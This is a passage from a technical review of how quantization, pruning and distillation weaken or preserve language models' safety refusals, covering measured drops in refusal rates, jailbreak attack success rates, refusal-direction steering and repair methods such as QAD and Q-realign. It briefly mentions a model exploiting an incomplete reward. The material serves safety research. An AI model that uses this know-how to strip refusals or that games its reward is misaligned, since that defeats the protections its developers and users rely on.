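Quantization can also change how a model handles questions about social groups. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models on 12,148 questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown". For example, the text might mention a grandfather and his grandson, and the question might be which of them was forgetful. Each model answered every question five times at each of five precisions.

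Rath and Maliakkal then looked at the questions where the full-precision model had never chosen the stereotyped answer. The table shows the percentage of these questions where the compressed model chose it at least once.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

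This method will show some increase even if the model's behaviour has not changed. A model that picks the stereotyped answer 5% of the time has a 77% chance of never picking it in five tries, and a 23% chance of picking it at least once in the next five. Such cases seem rare here, because fewer than 1% of questions changed at 8 bits. The increase at 3 bits is much too large to be due to sampling chance.

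The models did not clearly become more prejudiced. Between full precision and 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Each question has three choices, so if both averages cover the same responses, the share of answers that go against the stereotype rose from 6.1% to 12.7%. The extra guesses would then be split almost evenly between answers that match the stereotype and answers that go against it. This fits Rath and Maliakkal's finding that compressed models lose some of their ability to withhold judgment, but not their suggestion that the models fall back on stereotypes learned in pre-training.

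The answer format may have contributed too. The models answered with a single letter, and Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding changed how often each of their eight models chose the first option, regardless of its content. A model that developed a preference for one letter would stop choosing "unknown" on some questions even if its treatment of social groups had not changed.

Rath and Maliakkal also argue that standard quality measures miss these changes. They use perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Their abstract reports an increase of under 3% at 4 bits, but their results range from 2.8% to 10.5%. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by 83% in Phi and 27.5% in Qwen, which engineers would surely notice. Mistral supports their argument best, because its perplexity rose by only 10.2% while its answers changed on 17.7% of the questions it had previously answered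 without bias.

### What pruning removes

There is much less evidence about how pruning affects safety. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole transformer blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B each lost two of their 16 blocks, SmolLM2 1.7B lost four of 24, and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost seven of 28.

Dhoka and colleagues scored safety by averaging the refusal rate on 100 unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on 100 harmless prompts that sound unsafe. Llama scored 0.83 before pruning and kept 75% of that score afterwards, but it lost all its ability to call other programs correctly. The 75% figure overstates how well refusals survived, because a model that never refuses anything still scores 0.5 on this test. Counting only the points above 0.5, Llama kept 39% of its safety score and Qwen kept 37%.

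The loss is clearer in the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, which fell in every model, from between 66% and 97% before pruning to between 29% and 51% after. The test counts a reply as a refusal only if one of 27 set phrases appears near the start, so nonsense counts as a failure to refuse. Models pruned this way often write nonsense, so some of the replies counted as failures were probably useless rather than dangerous. Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models, and retraining that made a model less likely to refuse harmless prompts often made it less likely to refuse unsafe ones too.

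What pruning removes can matter more for safety than how much it removes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters compromised safety. Its own experiments pruned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by 30%. Sparing the parts most involved in safety led to refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning did with the same computing budget.

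Pruning can also strengthen refusals if engineers aim it at unsafe behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights that contribute to unsafe answers raised a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. Ordinary pruning methods choose which weights or blocks to remove by their effect on general performance. LinkedIn, for example, pruned its ranking model to preserve accuracy on the model's own task. That criterion does not specifically protect the weights that make a model refuse.

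## How can safety behaviour be kept or restored when a model is compressed?

A team that wants compression to preserve refusals can reorder the compression steps, train the compressed model to match the original, add a safety term to the quantization objective, or repair the model afterwards. Studies of reordering and matching have mostly measured accuracy, so their relevance to refusals has to be inferred. The safety results for the other two methods, which target safety directly, come from the teams that proposed them.

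### Weaker changes first

A team that both prunes and quantizes a model has to decide which to do first. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, propose a rule they call the Progressive Intensity Hypothesis: make the weaker change first and the stronger one later. They judge strength by how much performance each method costs when used alone. If $M$ is a performance score and $\phi$ the original model, the advantage of applying method $f_1$ before $f_2$ is

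$$A(f_1 \to f_2) = M(f_2(f_1(\phi))) - M(f_1(f_2(\phi))).$$

According to the hypothesis, this advantage grows as $f_2$ becomes stronger relative to $f_1$.

A pruning program uses the current weights to decide what to remove. If quantization has rounded those weights only slightly, the program makes nearly the same choices as it would have before, but after harsh rounding it may delete parts it would otherwise have kept. Kim and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when each part of the network ends up either pruned or quantized, only the parts whose treatment depends on the order contribute to the advantage of one order over the other.

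Kim and colleagues tested the rule on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, pruning 5% to 30% of the weights, quantizing to between 4 and 8 bits, and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text. The results followed the predicted trend. Choosing the right order often helped only a little, but it helped a lot when the alternative was harsh quantization followed by light pruning. With 5% pruning, the order made almost no difference at 8 bits, but at 4 bits quantizing first left perplexity 49.9 points higher than pruning first. They therefore reject an earlier conclusion that pruning should always come first. A team that prunes heavily and quantizes only to 8 bits would do better to quantize first.

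Distillation is another stage whose position in the order has to be chosen. Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Prune-Quantize-Distill*, tested four orders on three image classifiers, with the same training time for each stage. They removed half the weights and used 8-bit numbers throughout. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Order | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, quantize, distil | 79.62 | 78.69 | 81.42 |
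| Prune, distil, quantize | 79.00 | 78.20 | 80.90 |
| Quantize, prune, distil | 78.50 | 77.40 | 80.30 |
| Quantize, distil, prune | 76.60 | 75.10 | 78.80 |

Pruning last was clearly the worst choice, presumably because no training followed to repair the damage. The other differences are small, and the classifiers seem to have been undertrained. The uncompressed ResNet-18 reached only 78.37%, while the much smaller ResNet-20 reached 91.70% on the same images elsewhere in the paper.

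Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon-Taxed Transformers*, also recommend distilling last. To build a small model that detects duplicated code, they searched for a compact architecture, then pruned and quantized it. The resulting model was about 52% accurate, no better than guessing. Distillation from the original model then brought it to 93% precision and 96% recall, compared with 93% and 97% for the original. But their procedure quantizes the small network before its main training, so distillation may have taught the model most of its ability rather than restored what compression had removed. When they compared different orders of the compression steps, they left distillation out and measured speed, memory and carbon emissions, not accuracy.

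None of these experiments measured refusals, and the theory behind the weaker-first rule doesn't easily apply to refusals. Kim and colleagues assume that performance falls in proportion to the total squared error across layers. But in Kaya's experiments, reversing the rounding errors moved compliance in the opposite direction, even though the errors stayed exactly the same size. An order that minimises total error might therefore still produce the model that refuses less.

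The more useful lesson is to leave some training until after the last step that damages the model. For safety, that training also has to cover refusals. There is no particular reason to expect distilling on ranking data, as LinkedIn did, to restore anything but ranking accuracy.

### Training the compressed model to match the original

In quantization-aware training (QAT), engineers simulate the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. They usually train on example answers with the ordinary SFT loss. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) argue for quantization-aware distillation (QAD), in which they instead train the quantized model to reproduce the original's probabilities.

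NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format in which each block of 16 values shares a scale factor. On recent NVIDIA chips it allows two to three times the arithmetic speed of FP8, provided that both weights and activations use it. QAD works as follows:

1. Engineers take the finished 16-bit model, after all its SFT, reinforcement learning and merging, and freeze a copy as the teacher.
2. The student starts from the same weights. At each training step, the software rounds its weights and activations to the values NVFP4 can represent, so the student's predictions include the rounding errors.
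3. Teacher and student read the same text, and the software computes the forward KL divergence between their predictions for each next token.
4. The software adjusts a high-precision copy of the student's weights to reduce that divergence.
5. At the end, engineers round the weights permanently and serve the result.

Rounding has no useful slope for the fourth step, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The standard solution is to treat the slope as 1 when computing the update. On the 0.1 grid used earlier, a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2, but several small updates can move it past 0.25, after which it rounds to 0.3.

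Xin and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama Nemotron Super, a model with 49 billion parameters. They trained on about 0.3 billion tokens and measured the results on 5,000 held-out examples.

| Version | KL divergence from the original | Loss on the example answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 0 | 0.408 |
| Ordinary QAT | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| QAD | 0.004 | 0.416 |

Ordinary QAT looks perfect on the usual loss and QAD slightly worse, but the KL divergence shows that QAT has produced a substantially different model. This can happen because the loss depends only on the probability of the token in the example answer. Suppose the original model gives that token a probability of 0.6 and two alternatives 0.3 and 0.1. A retrained model that gives them 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35 has the same loss on this token, yet its KL divergence from the original is 0.41. Xin and colleagues describe QAT as,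 in effect, another post-training stage, so it carries the same risks to refusals as any other fine-tuning.

The difference was largest in models that had learned much of their ability through reinforcement learning. AceReason is a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code. The table shows its scores on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on a programming benchmark.

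| Version of AceReason | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 73.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |
| Rounded, no training | 69.4 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary QAT | 62.1 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| QAD on mathematics and code | 71.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| QAD on code only | 71.0 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| QAD on random tokens | 68.6 | 60.0 | 51.7 |

Ordinary QAT did worse than no training. It used data from AceReason's earlier SFT stage, and Xin and colleagues think that returning to this data undid some of what reinforcement learning had added. If a company ran QAT on older or unrelated examples, it could similarly weaken refusals that the developer had taught late in post-training. QAT and QAD performed about equally well on a vision-language model whose post-training was a single SFT stage.

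QAD uses little compute compared with the original post-training, but the five models in the study still needed between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens of training, and the teacher has to run alongside the student. The NVIDIA team tested its own company's models and chose the final checkpoint partly by its scores on the reported benchmarks, which probably inflates the results a little.

### What a close match implies for refusals

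QAD is encouraging for safety because its teacher is the full-precision checkpoint, the version a company is most likely to have tested. The student is trained to reproduce that checkpoint's behaviour, including whatever refusals it has. It isn't trained on example answers, which could move it away from the teacher's behaviour. In König and colleagues' experiment, control students that learned from an unmodified teacher of the same family kept nearly all their refusals, though the experiment involved no quantization.

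The code-only result also suggests that correcting errors on one kind of text also corrects them on another, since the same weights process both. But programming and competition mathematics both depend on long chains of reasoning. Refusing a harmful request is a much more distant skill, so training on code may not restore it. Training on random tokens recovered little or nothing, so the text evidently has to exercise the model in some relevant way.

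A KL divergence of 0.004 also does not rule out a large loss of refusals, because it is an average over about 8 million held-out tokens. Suppose that 50 of those tokens each decided whether the model refused a harmful request, and that compression cut the chance of refusing from 0.95 to 0.5. The model would lose nearly half of those refusals. The divergence at each of the 50 tokens would be 0.49, but together they would add only about 0.000003 to the average.

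Kaya's 4-bit Llama stayed close to the original model on harmless replies, but its behaviour on jailbreaks changed.

The same measure is much more informative when a team applies it to the right tokens, such as the opening token of a refusal. Pinsker's inequality states that if the KL divergence between two distributions is $D$, the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. If the divergence at that opening token is 0.004, the chance of opening with a refusal can have changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. If it is 0.311, the limit is 39 points.

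A team using QAD can therefore add harmful prompts to the training text and measure the divergence on held-out ones. It doesn't need to write refusals, because the teacher supplies the target. Xin and colleagues got good results on AceReason with text generated by the original model, including incorrect solutions, so the method doesn't seem to need every answer to be correct. They didn't try it on harmful prompts, though, and this use of QAD still needs a direct test.

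QAD also preserves the teacher's faults. If domain adaptation has already weakened the 16-bit checkpoint, a student that matches it perfectly will have the same weakness. Switching to a stronger teacher is not an easy fix. When NVIDIA's team distilled a 9-billion-parameter model from a 12-billion-parameter relative, the smaller model scored 69.8 on AIME 2025, compared with 71.5 when it learned from its own 16-bit version.

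### Reinforcement learning in low precision

Engineers can also run reinforcement learning on the quantized model itself. *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework from Together AI that supports this as well as QAD. The quantized model writes answers, a program or reward model scores them, and the software updates a high-precision copy of the weights, then rounds the updated weights for the next batch. All the heavy arithmetic in training uses 16-bit numbers, so teams can prepare a model for NVFP4 on older chips that can't run the format directly.

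On five mathematics benchmarks, this approach scored 2.7 points higher on average than 16-bit reinforcement learning followed by quantization, and training ran 1.23 times as fast. Xu and colleagues also provide some support for QAD from outside NVIDIA. On Qwen3.5-9B in NVFP4, QAD reached an average benchmark accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 65.4% for the best method without retraining. In MXFP4, another 4-bit format, the averages were 66.0% and 56.4%. LoRA reduced memory use by a factor of 2.9 but gave worse results than updating all the weights.

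The main safety appeal of low-precision reinforcement learning is that the model scored during training has the same format as the model users reach, so no rounding that training didn't account for follows the last round. In a conventional pipeline like T-Tech's, the served weights differ from any that were trained with rewards.

Training does not always simulate the served model exactly. Xu and colleagues found that NVFP4 models were generally better when training simulated only the rounding of weights, even though the served model also rounds activations. Safety tests should therefore run the exported model in the software that will serve it.

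Reinforcement learning also doesn't train the compressed model to behave like the original, as QAD does, unless engineers add a penalty for diverging from it. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure refusals, and T-Tech's experience shows how readily a model exploits an incomplete reward. A team could include harmful prompts and reward appropriate refusals, but it would also need harmless prompts that look suspicious, or the model could earn the maximum reward by refusing too often.

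### A push away from the base model

Some researchers build safety into the quantization objective instead of adding a training stage. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that most open-weight chat models have a published base model from before safety training. Their method makes the quantized model more like the chat model and less like the base model.

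They leave the weights themselves alone and learn a transformation to apply before rounding. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $X$ its input, then for any invertible matrix $T$,

$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X).$$

Doubling some weights and halving the matching inputs, for example, leaves the product unchanged but can make both sets of numbers easier to round. OSTQuant, an existing method, already chooses transformations of this kind to preserve general accuracy. Wee and colleagues replace its objective with

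$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, P_Q) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, P_Q),$$

where $P_Q$ stands for the quantized model's predictions and $\alpha$ is 0.75. They compute the pull over the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the push over the 500 on which the chat and base models disagree most. Llama 3.1's full vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

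The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. Both quantized versions use 4 bits for weights and activations.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16-bit | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Chat model, 16-bit | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| Quantized with OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| Quantized with the contrastive loss | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

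For Llama 3.1, the new loss recovered about half of the drop caused by OSTQuant. The gains for the other two models are too small to be more than weak evidence of a benefit. When Wee and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and the number of tokens in the push, Llama 3.1's score often changed by about a point with no clear pattern, and they chose the settings using the same benchmark. Compared with OSTQuant, average accuracy on 11 general tasks rose by 0.2 points for Llama 3.1 and fell by 1.1 for Llama 2 and 0.6 for Qwen2.

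SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusals, since Kharinaev and colleagues found that a multiple-choice score can completely miss a model's loss of refusals. Wee and colleagues report that on Qwen2 their method had the lowest attack success rate on AdvBench among the quantized versions they compared. This evidence is more relevant, but it covers only one model.

The objective has another problem. An appendix to the paper claims that a simpler version of the objective, with $\alpha = 1$ and the whole vocabulary included, is lowest when the quantized model exactly matches the chat model. This is false in a two-outcome example where the chat model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and the base model refuses it with probability 0.2.

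| Quantized model's refusal probability | Loss with $\alpha = 0.75$ | Loss with $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| 0.90 (matches the chat model) | −1.02 | −1.36 |
| 0.99 | −2.24 | −3.04 |

The loss keeps falling beyond the matching point and has no lower limit as the refusal probability approaches 1. In practice, the method can only change the rounding errors, which limits how much the model can change. But the full-vocabulary version broke down at $\alpha = 1$, where perplexity rose from about 8 to 69,031. Wee and colleagues attribute this to noise from unlikely tokens, but the lack of a lower limit on the loss seems at least as good an explanation.

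Overshooting favours refusal in this example, but the push doesn't treat harmful requests separately. It discourages whatever the base model prefers and the chat model doesn't, and the 128 samples that guide it come from Wikipedia. A team using the method should therefore check whether the model has begun refusing ordinary requests.

### Separating harmful prompts during quantization

Tan and colleagues use harmful prompts directly in their method, Q-realign. They found that fine-tuning moves a model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts closer together, so Q-realign is designed to move them apart again during quantization.

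They first train a simple classifier, or probe, on the activations at each layer of the original chat model. Each probe computes a score $w^\top h + b$ from the activations $h$, and learns to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Then they quantize the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, learning how to scale and clip the numbers before rounding. For harmless prompts, the objective is to keep the layer's output close to its value before quantization. For harmful prompts, the loss is

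$$\lambda \log\left(1 + e^{-(w^\top \hat{h} + b)}\right),$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the quantized activation and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the safety term. Leaving $\lambda$ aside, a score of −2 gives a loss of 2.13 and a score of +2 gives 0.13, so the program favours settings that move harmful prompts further onto their own side of the boundary.

The table compares the results with ordinary fine-tuning and with a simpler precaution called PTST, in which engineers fine-tune the model without a safety instruction in the prompt and add one when serving it. The figures are attack success rates (ASR), in percent, after LoRA training on Alpaca data containing varying shares of malicious examples.

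| Model and share of malicious data | Fine-tuned | PTST | Q-realign, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 3.07 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B, 5% | 40.38 | 11.53 | 7.88 |
| Llama 2 7B, 20% | 50.96 | 19.61 | 10.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 10% | 67.11 | 9.81 | 4.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 10% | 60.38 | 13.65 | 5.78 |

General-knowledge accuracy was 0.6 to 2.3 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and PTST had similar losses in most cases. Tan and colleagues report repairing a 7-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On the slower card they used for most experiments, the repair took 1.4 hours, while the fine-tuning before it took 14.5 hours.

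PTST achieves most of the improvement with no extra computation. With 5% malicious data, it removed 28.9 points of the damage to Llama 2, and Q-realign removed another 3.7. PTST depends on the safety instruction staying in the prompt, and it must be planned before fine-tuning starts, whereas Q-realign can repair a model whose problems are discovered later.

Most of the table also concerns damage from malicious training data. A company that screens its data is closer to the first row, where ASR was already low. The results do not show that Q-realign can undo harm caused by quantization itself, because the main tests use 8-bit numbers, which usually change refusals little. After training on 10% malicious data, Llama 2 had an ASR of 8.65% at 8 bits and 13.63% with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

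When Tan and colleagues reduced activations to 4 bits as well, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 2.88%, the lowest of all, but accuracy also fell from 47.77% to 28.36% and the answers were becoming incoherent. The same thing happened when they calibrated with harmful prompts alone. A model that writes nonsense seldom gives usable instructions, so a low ASR is meaningful only alongside evidence that the model still works.

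Their tests of usefulness cover general knowledge, school mathematics and judging the sentiment of film reviews. A model could do as well as before on all of these tests and still start refusing harmless questions about medicines or fraud. This is plausible because the scaling and clipping settings apply to every prompt, including harmless ones that resemble the harmful calibration set.

### Repairing the finished model

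A team can also restore safety behaviour after quantizing a model. Q-resafe, a method from 2025, does this by fine-tuning the quantized model. Because the repair comes after quantization, that quantization cannot undo it.

Wee and colleagues, who propose a competing method, argue that this one needs additional curated safety data, which many companies lack. They also object that it quantizes only weights and keeps some of them at higher precision, which reduces the saving. Because activations stay in 16-bit form, a chip can't use the fast 4-bit arithmetic that motivates formats like NVFP4. This limitation matters much less to a team that quantizes mainly to save memory.

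SafeSteer corrects the student by distilling from a teacher that engineers have steered towards refusal. They add a positive multiple of the refusal direction to the teacher's activations, which makes it more likely to refuse without any training. This reverses the operation that König and colleagues used to weaken Llama.

The approach has an advantage over QAD, because the target can be safer than the model being repaired. If a tuned model refuses a request with probability 0.7 and steering raises that to 0.95, the student is trained to match the 0.95. Engineers need only a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones to find the direction, so they don't need written refusals. The method assumes that the model still has a usable refusal direction. That is plausible if fine-tuning has left the model's recognition of harm intact, as Guo and colleagues believe, but less plausible if it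 has blurred the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, as Tan and colleagues believe.

It is hard to predict how much of the teacher's caution would reach the student. In König and colleagues' experiments, only part of the change in a teacher passed to its students, but those students were trained only on harmless prompts. Distilling on harmful prompts should transfer refusals more directly, but a strongly steered teacher may also refuse harmless requests and teach the student to do the same. A sensible precaution is to steer the teacher only on harmful prompts and use its unsteered predictions on the rest.

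### Choosing without the original safety data

A company that has adapted a downloaded model usually has the developer's chat checkpoint, its own tuned checkpoint and its own task data. It doesn't have the examples or human preferences used to train the model to refuse. The methods differ a good deal in how they make up for this missing data.

| Method | Source of the safety behaviour | Other data | Reported cost |
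|---|---|---|---|
| QAD | The 16-bit checkpoint being compressed | 0.3 to 6 billion tokens of text | Full training run, with the teacher running alongside |
| Contrastive loss | The difference between chat and base models | 128 Wikipedia samples | 26 minutes on a data-centre processor for 7 billion parameters |
| Q-realign | Probes trained on the developer's chat model | 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts for the probes; 150 and 50 for calibration | About 40 minutes on a consumer card for 7 billion parameters |

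The choice of method depends mainly on the tuned checkpoint, so the team should test its refusals before compressing it. If it still refuses about as well as the developer's version, the goal is to preserve that behaviour. Staying at 8 bits is the simplest option, since most studies have found little change at that precision. If the team needs 4 bits, QAD with harmful prompts mixed into the training text has the best rationale, though the direct evidence so far is about accuracy rather than safety.

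If the tuned checkpoint has already lost refusals, the developer's chat model is a better target for the compressed model to match. Of these methods, Q-realign takes the least compute among those that use the chat model to repair refusals. The team could also use two teachers in one distillation, with the developer's model supplying the targets on harmful prompts and the tuned model supplying them on everything else. This would be an extension of QAD, but it would need testing, because the student has to learn which prompts belong to which teacher.

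All of these options use prompts instead of model answers, and prompts are far easier to collect. Tan and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a public dataset, BeaverTails. Public prompts tend to cover general dangers, so a bank would have to write its own about money laundering or account takeover, along with legitimate questions on the same subjects. It should also keep some prompts of each kind out of training and calibration, because a model's refusals on the prompts used to repair it are weak evidence of how it will respond to others.

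## How does continuous online distillation work, and what can drift?

Continuous online distillation keeps a released model up to date by repeatedly training it on new user requests. A stronger teacher model either answers those requests or grades the released model's answers. Each round produces a new checkpoint, so safety test results apply only until the next update.

"Online" has three meanings in this research. It can mean that the teacher runs during training and can respond to what the student does, whereas an offline teacher writes all its answers beforehand. It can mean that the student learns from text it has just written, as in on-policy distillation. It can also mean that a company updates the model while people are using it. Continuous online distillation requires only the third. For example, a team could collect a month of user requests, have the teacher answer them, and then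 train the student on the saved answers. The teacher wouldn't run during training, and the student wouldn't learn from its own text. Results for one kind of online training may not hold for another, and the best evidence for on-policy distillation comes from training before release.

### Learning from the student's own text

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version of the method:

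1. The student receives a prompt and writes a reply.
2. The teacher processes the same prompt and reply, and the software records how probable the teacher finds each token. This takes a single run of the teacher, because the text already exists.
3. For each token, the software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

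Averaged over many replies, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S \,\|\, P_T) = \sum_y P_S(y)\,\log\frac{P_S(y)}{P_T(y)},$$

which has the student first, while forward KL has the teacher first. Take the earlier example of a harmful request that the teacher refuses with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.6. When the student refuses, it earns $\log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$. When it complies, it earns $\log(0.1/0.4) = -1.39$. The average is $0.6 \times 0.41 - 0.4 \times 1.39 = -0.311$, so the reverse KL is 0.311 nats.

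Training on the student's own text matters because small mistakes compound. If a student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something its teacher never would, a 200-token reply has an 87% chance of containing at least one such token. A student trained only on the teacher's text must then continue from text unlike anything in its training data. This also affects refusals, because a cautious teacher almost never begins with "Sure, here are the steps", so the student can't learn about that opening from the teacher's saved replies. If the student writes that opening during on-policy training, the training penalises it immediately because the teacher gives it a low probability.

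*PolicyAlign* (2026) argues for reverse KL in safety training specifically. It uses one model as both student and teacher, but gives the teacher a written safety policy to follow. It aims to stop the student from assigning probability to answers that break the policy, which reverse KL penalizes more heavily than forward KL does. If a teacher complies with a harmful request one time in a thousand and the student one time in ten, the reverse KL is 0.37 nats and the forward KL is 0.10.

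Reverse KL has a weakness, though, when a student has almost stopped refusing. If $s$ and $t$ are the student's and teacher's refusal probabilities, the two losses push the student's preference for refusing over complying with strength

$$\text{forward: } t - s, \qquad \text{reverse: } s(1-s)\left(\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{s}{1-s}\right).$$

For a teacher that refuses 90% of the time, this gives:

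| Student's refusal probability | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Once the student has nearly stopped refusing, on-policy training barely pushes it back toward refusing, because it rarely writes a refusal that training could reward. Thinking Machines Lab says more generally that SFT can introduce new behaviours, while reverse KL selects among behaviours the student already has. A team that notices the loss of refusals early can therefore repair it on-policy, but a team that notices late may need SFT on written refusals first.

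Most of the useful signal about a refusal is likely to come from its first few tokens. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that once a student's text becomes unsafe, the teacher's guidance on later tokens collapses. In a worked example from Thinking Machines Lab, the teacher penalised the words that led a student into a mistake, but not the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from the text before it.

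Few studies directly compare distillation methods on safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pre-training and a student of the same size that had not. On-policy distillation brought the student closest to the teacher on a measure of change in attack success rate, and largely preserved the student's usefulness. Off-policy distillation from the same teacher could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety post-training did.

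On-policy training may also reduce the risk that a teacher steered towards refusal will produce students that refuse everything. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the steered teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless everyday instructions, but the students distilled from it did not over-refuse. However, such instructions are an easy test of over-refusal.

### New facts and old skills

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether distillation can protect a model's old skills when a company updates it to teach it something new. The lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which weakened its ability to follow instructions. It then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the updated model on-policy, using general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

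| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost skill, and the model's knowledge of the documents also improved. The engineers suggest that better chat ability helped the model use what it had learned. LoRA was not a substitute, because the model trained with it learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

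The fixed teacher seems to be essential. When the engineers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, it got worse at following instructions. Their explanation is that any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so each update changes the model a little, and the saved answers then no longer match it. A fixed teacher gives the student the same target throughout training.

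*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar result without on-policy text. The method uses two copies of a model. The frozen teacher is given the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The student has to match those predictions without being given the beginning, so it can succeed only by storing the information in its weights. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on new documents, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its instruction-following score by nearly 15 points and its mathematics score by more than 25. With context distillation, each score fell by under 5 points.

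The most important finding for safety from Padmanabhan and colleagues is that the skills post-training had improved most also declined most under fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9, while general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Refusals come largely from post-training, so they are probably fragile too. This is an inference, because the seven benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics and coding but not safety. They also found that adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, or rewriting the documents in the model's own words, did little to reduce the decline.

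In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model on-policy from demonstrations, without a reward function, by using its ability to learn from its prompt.

#### Fixed and live teacher data

*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ongoing work on a method called OLIVE. The student begins an answer or a task, the teacher takes over partway through, and the student learns from the teacher's part. The method doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher can be a commercial model that returns only text.

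Wang and colleagues compared OLIVE with training on a fixed set of teacher demonstrations. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the test was ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. With fixed data, the student stopped improving after two passes. OLIVE was behind for those two passes but kept improving, and led by 13% after five.

The fixed set contained one demonstration per task, reused in every pass, while OLIVE collected new teacher text each time. Some of OLIVE's advantage may therefore come from more varied data rather than from matching the data to the student. A separate comparison on reasoning puzzles partly addresses this. The offline method there also used student-written openings, but all from the original student, and it still did worse than a method that refreshed them as the student changed.

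In a further experiment that comes closer to repeated updates, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on five kinds of task in sequence. On the last one, OLIVE scored 13.0 points higher than training on fixed data, presumably because the fixed demonstrations had become a poorer match for a model changed by four earlier rounds of training. OLIVE also caused less forgetting on tests of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, but Wang and colleagues did not measure refusals.

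OLIVE could in principle teach a student to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. This would require a teacher that reliably stops at that point, but Kaya's experiments with partly written replies suggest that many models continue them.

### Distillation in frontier models

Several leading developers now use on-policy distillation before release, mostly to combine specialists. The clearest account is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trains separate experts for domains such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO. More than ten of these experts then teach one student, which minimises

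$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

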